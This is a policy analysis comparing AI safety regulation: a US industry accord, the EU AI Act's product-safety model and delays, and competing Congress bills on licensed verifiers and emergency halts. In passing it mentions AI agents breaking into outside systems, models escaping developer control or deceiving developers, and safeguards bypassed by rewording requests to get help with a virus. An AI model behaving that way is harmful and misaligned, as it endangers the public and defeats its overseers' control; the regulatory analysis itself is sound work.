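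The administration's next step relied mainly on the companies. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

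The accord covers more than the June order, since it includes biological and chemical risks, whether models behave as intended, and the training period. But each company hires its own auditor, much as English builders chose their own inspectors before the Grenfell fire. An auditor that finds too many problems may worry about losing the contract, and no public body has to act on the auditor's findings.

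At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

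## The EU AI Act and the product-safety system it was built on

The European Union passed a binding law on AI two years before American companies signed their accord. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extended the system that already covered toys, lifts and medical devices instead of creating a new one. EU officials had been running that system for decades, so the legislators had the knowledge of an existing regime that the LessWrong respondent thought a good design needs. Even so, an amendment postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI by at least a year, six days before the first of them were due to apply.

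### How Europe regulates products

In 1985 European governments stopped trying to write every technical detail of product safety into law, which could take years for a single product. Since then, legislation has set broad requirements and private standards bodies have worked out the details. The law on toys, for example, forbids parts that a small child could choke on. Under the standard, a toy for children under three fails if any loose part fits inside a small cylinder of a specified size.

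Experts from companies, public bodies and other groups draft these standards, and national standards organisations vote on them. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the product meets the matching legal requirement unless they have evidence that it does not. Makers may show compliance in other ways, but *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that without standards every maker would have to devise its own way of proving compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare the results.

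Before selling a product, the maker carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements. Makers of most low-risk products do this themselves. Riskier products, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor called a notified body, which a national government authorises and the maker pays. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The product can go on sale without approval from a public agency, unlike drugs in the United States, which need FDA approval. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order a recall. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces the present system to two laws from 2008 and a 2019 regulation on market surveillance.

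The outside assessors have a mixed record. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland kept certifying its quality controls. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and made every notified body qualify again. Too few qualified in time, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. Anyone drafting the AI Act therefore had a recent example of new rules taking effect before enough assessors had qualified.

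### The same parts, applied to AI

The unit the Act regulates is an AI system with an intended purpose. Some systems count as high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as certain medical devices. Others count as high-risk because companies or authorities use them in one of eight sensitive areas, which include biometrics, education, employment, policing and migration. The table matches each part of the product system to its counterpart in the Act, using the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

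| Product system | High-risk AI |
|---|---|
| Broad legal requirements | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Standards | Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, with the same presumption of conformity |
| Conformity assessment | By the provider in seven of the eight areas; sometimes by a notified body for biometrics; under the existing product rules for AI in products |
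| CE mark | A digital mark for software |
| Market surveillance | National authorities that can demand documents and order a fix, withdrawal or recall |

### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks in these areas, but never those that profile people. The ranking software profiles candidates, so it has to meet all the requirements.

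The company, which the Act calls the provider, sets up a quality management system and looks for foreseeable harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, software trained on past hiring decisions may learn to prefer men. The training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people who will apply. The company may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions.

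The company then tests the software against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. It must also build in automatic logging and a way for recruiters to override a ranking. Its technical file describes the design choices and the origin of the data, and includes the signed, dated test reports.

For this kind of software, the conformity assessment is called internal control. The company verifies its own quality system, examines its own technical file, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs the declaration, adds the CE mark, registers the software in an EU database and starts selling. It doesn't have to apply for permission, but it must keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

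Employers have duties too. They must assign a trained person to oversee the software, keep any logs they control for at least six months and tell applicants that the software is in use. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the advance plans for changes to medical devices, which would also suit fine-tuned models, but under the Act the provider both writes the plan and assesses it.

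Self-assessment mainly affects $h$ in the earlier inequality, the share of warnings on which developers act. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it has more reason to act on a bad test result. Self-assessment probably has less effect on the share of dangerous systems that tests catch, because the company still chooses the tests.

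### Disagreements, refusals and checks

A notified body can look beyond what the provider submits. When it assesses a biometric system, it can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests and run its own. It may examine the trained model only if other reasonable methods have failed. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the provider can appeal. The Act sets no deadline for the notified body's decision, and the provider cannot sell the system while it waits. But the provider chooses which notified body to hire, which creates the same conflict of interest that competing building inspectors have in England.

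An authority that finds a breach in a system already on sale can give the company up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system nationally and must notify the other member states. If neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must restrict the system too. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. Rules that grant building permits as of right may not cover this kind of danger.

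National authorities supervise the notified bodies, and the Commission can suspend one that fails to meet its requirements if the national government does not. Companies can challenge authorities' decisions in court. Self-assessment is the weak point, because no outsider has to read a company's technical file unless an authority decides to investigate.

### Standards, rights and assessors

In 2023 the Commission asked for AI standards by April 2025. In August 2025, *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on AI inspection of medical devices, listed work on data quality and conformity assessment as not yet begun. In January 2026, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) found that the standards were still under development, so no company could yet claim the presumption of conformity. The paper also tested a private assessment catalogue on facial emotion recognition and concluded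 that it helped organise an evaluation but could not replace the legal procedure.

The company with the ranking software could have gone ahead without standards, since internal control does not require them, but it would have had to guess what proof an authority would accept. Other providers could not have assessed themselves. A provider of biometric systems must use a notified body if no standards or equivalent Commission rules exist. Some product makers may assess themselves only if they apply standards or Commission rules that cover every AI requirement. Late standards therefore create extra work for assessors.

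If standards are late, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. But these were delayed too, according to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex.

Deciding what an AI standard should measure is harder. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as combining product safety with fundamental rights. Testers can check whether a toy part is too small by placing it in a cylinder, but they have no similar test for whether hiring software discriminates.

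Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 200 of the men and 150 of the women have the experience the employer wants. Software that shortlists exactly those people makes no mistakes, but it picks 40% of the men and 30% of the women. It would pass a standard based on accuracy and fail one that required equal selection rates. A court applying EU discrimination law would ask whether the employer had a legitimate reason to demand that experience and whether the demand was necessary. The court might accept the demand for a surgeon but not for a receptionist, even if the software and the figures were the same. A standard can therefore require companies to measure and report both rates, but it cannot settle in advance which gaps are lawful.

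Assessors and public authorities were also scarce. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many were late. The amendment temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI inside them too, if an earlier check covered their independence and competence. They must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. The amendment's preamble, read literally, ends the temporary power at about that time, six months before the AI rules for products apply, when demand is likely to be highest. The operative text requires only that they have applied by then, so the problem may never arise. Even with this power, notified bodies may still lack staff who understand AI.

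### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems that had an intended purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The chapter requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

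Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. DeepSeek's V3 would fall below the Act's threshold, but the Commission can also designate smaller models because of their abilities or impact. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also cover models with published weights, which the White House framework leaves out.

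No standards existed for any of this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice with input from companies and civil society, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign this chapter send a report on a model's systemic risks, normally by the time of release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report resembles a safety case, but the code doesn't require developers to get approval before release. Following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity either, although they can use it to show how they comply.

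### From proposal to postponement

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) proposed that the high-risk rules start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were ready. It also proposed final dates on which the rules would start even without that confirmation. Legislators kept the final dates but dropped the link to standards.

| Rules | Original date | November 2025 proposal | Enacted |
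|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Fines for developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| High-risk systems in the eight areas | 2 August 2026 | When support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | When support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

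Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of product laws delayed them until May, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The deal exempted machinery from the Act's main high-risk requirements and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July.

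With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises them not to count on another extension. But the duties will again start whether or not the standards exist. The Commission's version would have avoided this for a while, but it would also have given industry experts on the standards committees a reason to work slowly.

The amended Act also exempts systems already on sale before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. Ranking software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though providers and employers must comply by August 2030 if the software is meant for public authorities. Companies have a reason to launch early, as English developers did before the new building levy. They also have a reason to avoid major improvements afterwards, since these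 could end the exemption.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

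The amendment also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's new powers to those of European competition regulators. The office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change its fines. Companies know these rules beforehand, unlike those Anthropic faced in the June letter.

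The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment that one of these systems needs before sale. The EU has therefore moved closer to approval by a public body for a small group of systems. The preamble calls for enough money and permanent expert staff, but the amendment provides no budget. Investigations with inspections and rights of defence tend to take a year or more, so the first four months of fining powers are weak evidence of how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules.

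### Failed design, adjustment or lobbying?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has only gained time. The hiring example supports part of this criticism. Another 16 months will help the standards bodies finish their drafts, but it won't settle which gaps between men and women are lawful. That does not make the requirements excessive, since a company selling ranking software ought to know which applicants the software tends to reject.

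According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, presented the delay as an ordinary adjustment to get standards and guidelines in place first, and denied "backing down from the rules". Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the delay inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the original date. The history of medical device regulation also suggests such delays are normal in this system. But even if each extension is sensible, a system that keeps setting dates it can't meet has a design problem.

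Lobbying played some part too. TRT World mentions media reports that large American and European technology companies had pressed for easier rules, and *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) describes concern among industry and member states that neither companies nor regulators were ready. Yet legislators kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to the biggest American developers. They also strengthened the AI Office and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lobbying better explains the treatment of machinery, whose makers had long complained about overlapping rules.

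The late standards made some delay hard to avoid, and lobbying probably influenced the exceptions. The design failed more narrowly than Raposo suggests. Legislators set the date by which companies had to comply but could not control when standards bodies and national governments would finish their part. They also copied product-safety procedures without the decades of accident data, established tests and experienced assessors that make those procedures work for toys.

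During the delay, discrimination and data protection law still protect job applicants, and the Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. But a rejected applicant who suspects bias will find it hard to prove. The logs and test reports the Act requires would help, because public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain them through the market surveillance authority. If the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027, the postponement will look like an adjustment that delayed better evidence for applicants by 16 months. A second postponement for the same reasons would be much harder to defend.

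## The FRONTIER Act and competing bills in Congress

American AI companies will choose their own auditors under September's accord with Trump. Three proposals in Congress would change who checks developers and who can halt their models. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private assessors and would let the department halt a model in an emergency. A draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let assessors register without a licence and would let only a judge halt a model. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the National Security Agency review models itself before release. None had passed by December 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a fourth plan, still in negotiation, that would add a legal duty of care.

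### Outside assessors inside the companies

The default these proposals must beat improved while Congress was considering them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged all frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive quickly committed to do so, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Anthropic promised evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops.

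In October Anthropic gave this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

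Assessors embedded at a company may notice problems that it would leave out of a formal submission. They therefore probably raise $c_0$ in the earlier inequality, the share of dangerous models that voluntary tests catch. They do less for $h$, the share of warnings that developers heed, because they cannot stop a release. The company also chooses which assessors to admit, and a competitor can refuse to admit any. A law would therefore add most at the developers least willing to be examined.

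### Bank examiners, brokers and accountants

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, whom American regulators station full-time at the largest banks. But those examiners work for a public agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR has only its agreement with the company and its right to publish.

Even examiners with legal powers can miss a lot. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives traded in London. A Senate investigation found that the bank had told them little about the trades, and that the examiners had not followed up on reports of breached risk limits.

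FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, is a private organisation with public duties. Brokers who deal with the public must join it and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. FINRA can hire people who know the industry and change its rules without waiting for Congress. But it can be slow to act against a member. Its own review found that several people had warned it between 2003 and 2005 about the investments sold by Allen Stanford, whose $7 billion fraud collapsed in 2009.

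Auditing of company accounts is the closest match for the FRONTIER Act, because the company hires and pays a private auditor. The audit firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they examined, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The overall rate is probably lower, because the inspectors pick many audits that look risky, but the problem persisted after more than 20 years of inspections.

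### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

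Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the trial cannot show which change mattered most.

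Studies of other industries support the same conclusion. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings of the same bonds during the years in the early 1970s when Moody's charged the companies issuing bonds and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

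Competition between assessors can make this worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study was observational, but its findings fit what happened when English builders could choose their own inspectors.

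AI assessors may behave better than garages because they are few, well known and closely watched. But their mistakes are harder to detect. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, whereas two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the bill, which has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Each tier has all the duties of the tier above it in the table.

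| Tier | Who belongs | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
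| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer keeps its own promises, while the independent verification organisation, or verifier, judges whether those promises are good enough. The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or evading control. Unlike *Certified Safe*, the Act therefore includes benefits as well as risks in the assessment, as drug regulators do.

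The tiers leave a gap because a developer must pass both financial tests. A company that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would be only a frontier developer, with no auditor or verifier. Officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them, which helps smaller companies but makes it harder to keep the thresholds up to date as training gets cheaper.

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. Commerce can revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Verifiers see unredacted records, can question staff, and report at least every six months. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, and officials can review redactions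 that look excessive.

But the developer still chooses the verifier and presumably pays it. The Act forbids linking the yearly auditor's pay to the result, but leaves Commerce to set the equivalent rule for verifiers. The Act also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. This protection may persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, but it makes the threat of losing their licence the main reason to be strict.

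Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, so it has $100 million to lose. (All these figures are invented.) A harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, which costs the verifier $30 million on average. A lenient report costs it its licence, and the same $100 million, only if someone finds out. If only a catastrophe would reveal the leniency, and the chance of one is 1%, the average cost is $1 million. If Commerce repeats enough assessments to catch 40% of lenient reports, the average cost rises to $40 million, more than that of a harsh report. The Act allows Commerce to order repeat assessments but doesn't require any, although they were part of what worked in Gujarat.

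A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The June draft of the bill would have given CAISI, the department's testing body, $100 million a year for standards and overseeing verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The July text omits that sum and only lets the department charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

The Act handles timing better than the EU did. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing one with room for a client, so the requirement cannot take effect before a verifier exists. But a single small verifier could start the one-year period for every developer, and an administration that disliked the law could delay the requirement by licensing nobody. GAO, Congress's auditor, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their independence and whether they can meet demand.

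### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the draft applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Either is enough, so the framework would cover the company with a $20 billion model and no customers.

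Evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that there would be no licence or minimum standard, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Commerce could not set standards later either.

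To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

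The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other ways. Hashim praises its rules on company security, on models that break out of containment and on AI that automates AI research. It also employs evaluators continuously and gives them better access to information, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft protects whistleblowers too. The FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel for employees to report incidents, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises it for dropping the whistleblower protections in its June draft.

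### Gottheimer's bill

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would create the mandatory review that Trump's June order avoided. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

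The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. A substantially modified model would need another review. The table compares the three proposals on the five questions.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Gottheimer's bill |
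|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits what? | Very large developers open their records, staff and systems to a verifier | Covered developers publish safety plans and reports and undergo regular evaluation | Developers give the NSA each covered model and its test results before release |
| Who judges, and on what information? | A licensed verifier; in an emergency, the Commerce Secretary | A registered evaluator; a judge decides on any halt | The NSA, using its own review and the developer's information |
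| How do the parties settle disagreement? | Written replies; a hearing at Commerce if it halts the model | Argument before the judge | Commerce regulations would probably decide |
| What follows a refusal or a missed deadline? | A bad report does not block release; a first emergency order lapses within 45 days | The model stays available until a judge acts | The developer follows the recommendations, but may release if the review is late |
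| Who checks the judges? | Commerce can revoke licences; GAO studies the market; a court reviews final orders | Higher courts check the judge; Commerce has little control over evaluators | Courts and Congress, though much of the evidence would be secret |

### One failed safeguard under each bill

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model in three weeks. Its verifier finds that users can get the model to help them grow a dangerous virus simply by rewording their requests. The developer thinks the finding is exaggerated and wants to keep the launch date.

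Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier sends its report to the developer and Commerce at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the results to Commerce and publish a summary. None of these steps stops the developer from launching on day 21. The Act fines developers up to $1 million a day for failing to report or to give the verifier access, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. It does require Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

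The procedure changes if the verifier considers a catastrophe imminent, which the Act defines as "present or impending". The verifier must then tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it. If there is time, the developer first gets a chance to fix the problem. The order must describe the danger, the preliminary grounds for acting and the conditions for lifting it. It covers fine-tuned versions of the model unless the Secretary decides otherwise.

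The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the government must show its evidence and prove its case. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

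Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce would then have to prepare a case for the judge, and the developer could launch while the two sides argued it. A developer that expected such a finding could have hired a more lenient evaluator. A judge could stop the launch under the draft's procedure only if there was an imminent risk on the draft's list.

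Under Gottheimer's bill, which does not rely on a verifier, the developer would have to give the NSA information about its safety tests, so the agency should learn of any flaw a hired tester finds. If the NSA agreed with the tester and recommended better safeguards, the developer would generally have to add them before launching. If the NSA did not finish its review in time, the developer could launch with the flaw in place. Until 1962, drug law also treated the regulator's silence as approval. An overworked NSA reviewer might be tempted to gain time by declaring the submission incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

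### Should evaluators need a licence?

Bullock calls licensing "the bare minimum" and expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest, least bothersome audits. The evidence from Gujarat and emissions testing supports this prediction. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would propose requirements for evaluators. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

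Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, defends competition between licensed verifiers on the grounds that verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. That is an advantage in a field that changes this fast, but developers would be the customers, and they may prefer a lenient verifier to an accurate one. If Commerce or a lottery assigned verifiers to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, verifiers could still compete for licences on the quality of their methods.

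A licence also cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because it requires a verifier to weigh a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In practice, the verifier would probably judge the company's security, testing and safeguards, which is useful but does not prove that a model is safe.

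Industry critics called the June draft's auditing regime "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors answer that the bill exempts smaller companies. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

### Are 50 casualties too many?

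Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that people used for fraud. Cimino answered that the threshold came from California law and probably needed reconsidering. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so the objection also applies to it, although the Act lists more risks, including theft and extortion by a model acting alone.

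Mowshowitz overstates the case when he argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have triggered anything under such a threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report any loss of control over a frontier model, whatever the damage, and Cimino says that Anthropic's draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The threshold mainly limits when the government can halt a model. A high threshold is easier to defend for that power, since other laws still apply to smaller harms, but fifty serious injuries is an odd threshold if a model could cause forty every week without reaching it.

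### Who should be able to halt a model?

Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that it would require the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Bullock partly defends the company because the powers its draft weakens are the ones a president could most easily abuse against a developer he disliked, and Anthropic had just spent 18 days under such an order.

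Cimino compares the proposal to workplace safety law, under which officials also go to court to stop an urgent danger. But that law lets a court act before hearing from the employer, with an order that lasts up to five days. A similar rule for AI would answer much of the criticism, because it would let the government stop a model quickly while still requiring prompt review by a judge.

The FRONTIER Act goes too far the other way. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary makes it final, except on constitutional claims. The June dispute lasted less than half of the 45 days such an order can run, so Anthropic could have gone through the same dispute under the Act without a judge examining the evidence. It would at least have received reasons and a list of what to fix. A provisional order that lapsed after a week or two unless a judge extended it would combine the strengths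 of both bills.

Both proposals are meant to prevent another improvised order, but it isn't clear that either would. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of an imminent catastrophe, but they could still try export controls by citing a smaller or slower danger. Politico reported that Anthropic's draft forbids every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls in place. Commerce runs those controls, so it might be able to send another is-informed letter without going to the judge.

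### Can the government do the testing itself?

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. He is right about the clearances, because testers need secret intelligence to know which weaknesses foreign hackers are looking for. His point about capacity also applies to the government, whose own testing centre has a small budget. The NSA is far larger, but reviews of covered models would compete with its other work, and every late review would count in the developer's favour.

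The usual objection to mandatory review is that it causes delay. Gottheimer told New Jersey 101.5 that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and its deadline limits how long developers have to wait. A developer that substantially changed its model every two months could still be under review half the time, or all the time if the NSA always took its extension. Developers would need fewer reviews if they could agree a plan of future changes in advance, as medical device makers can.

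The NSA would also test for weapons and cyberattack risks, not for whether a model deceives its developer or escapes control. Its review would come just before release, by which time the developer may have used the model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would cover both gaps, so the two bills could work together: verifiers would examine the company all year, and the NSA would run the tests that need secret information. The law would then need a procedure for disagreements between the verifier and the NSA, perhaps with a timetable like the one for export licences.

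## What keeps designs from being adopted

California turned a vetoed AI bill into a law within a year, while Congress had passed none of its frontier AI bills by early December 2026. Legislators in both places had detailed text to work from, so a lack of ideas does not explain the difference.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table draws on the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

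| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training and send it to the attorney general | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; incident reports go to the state's emergency services office |
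| Computing providers | Must have safeguards too | No duties |
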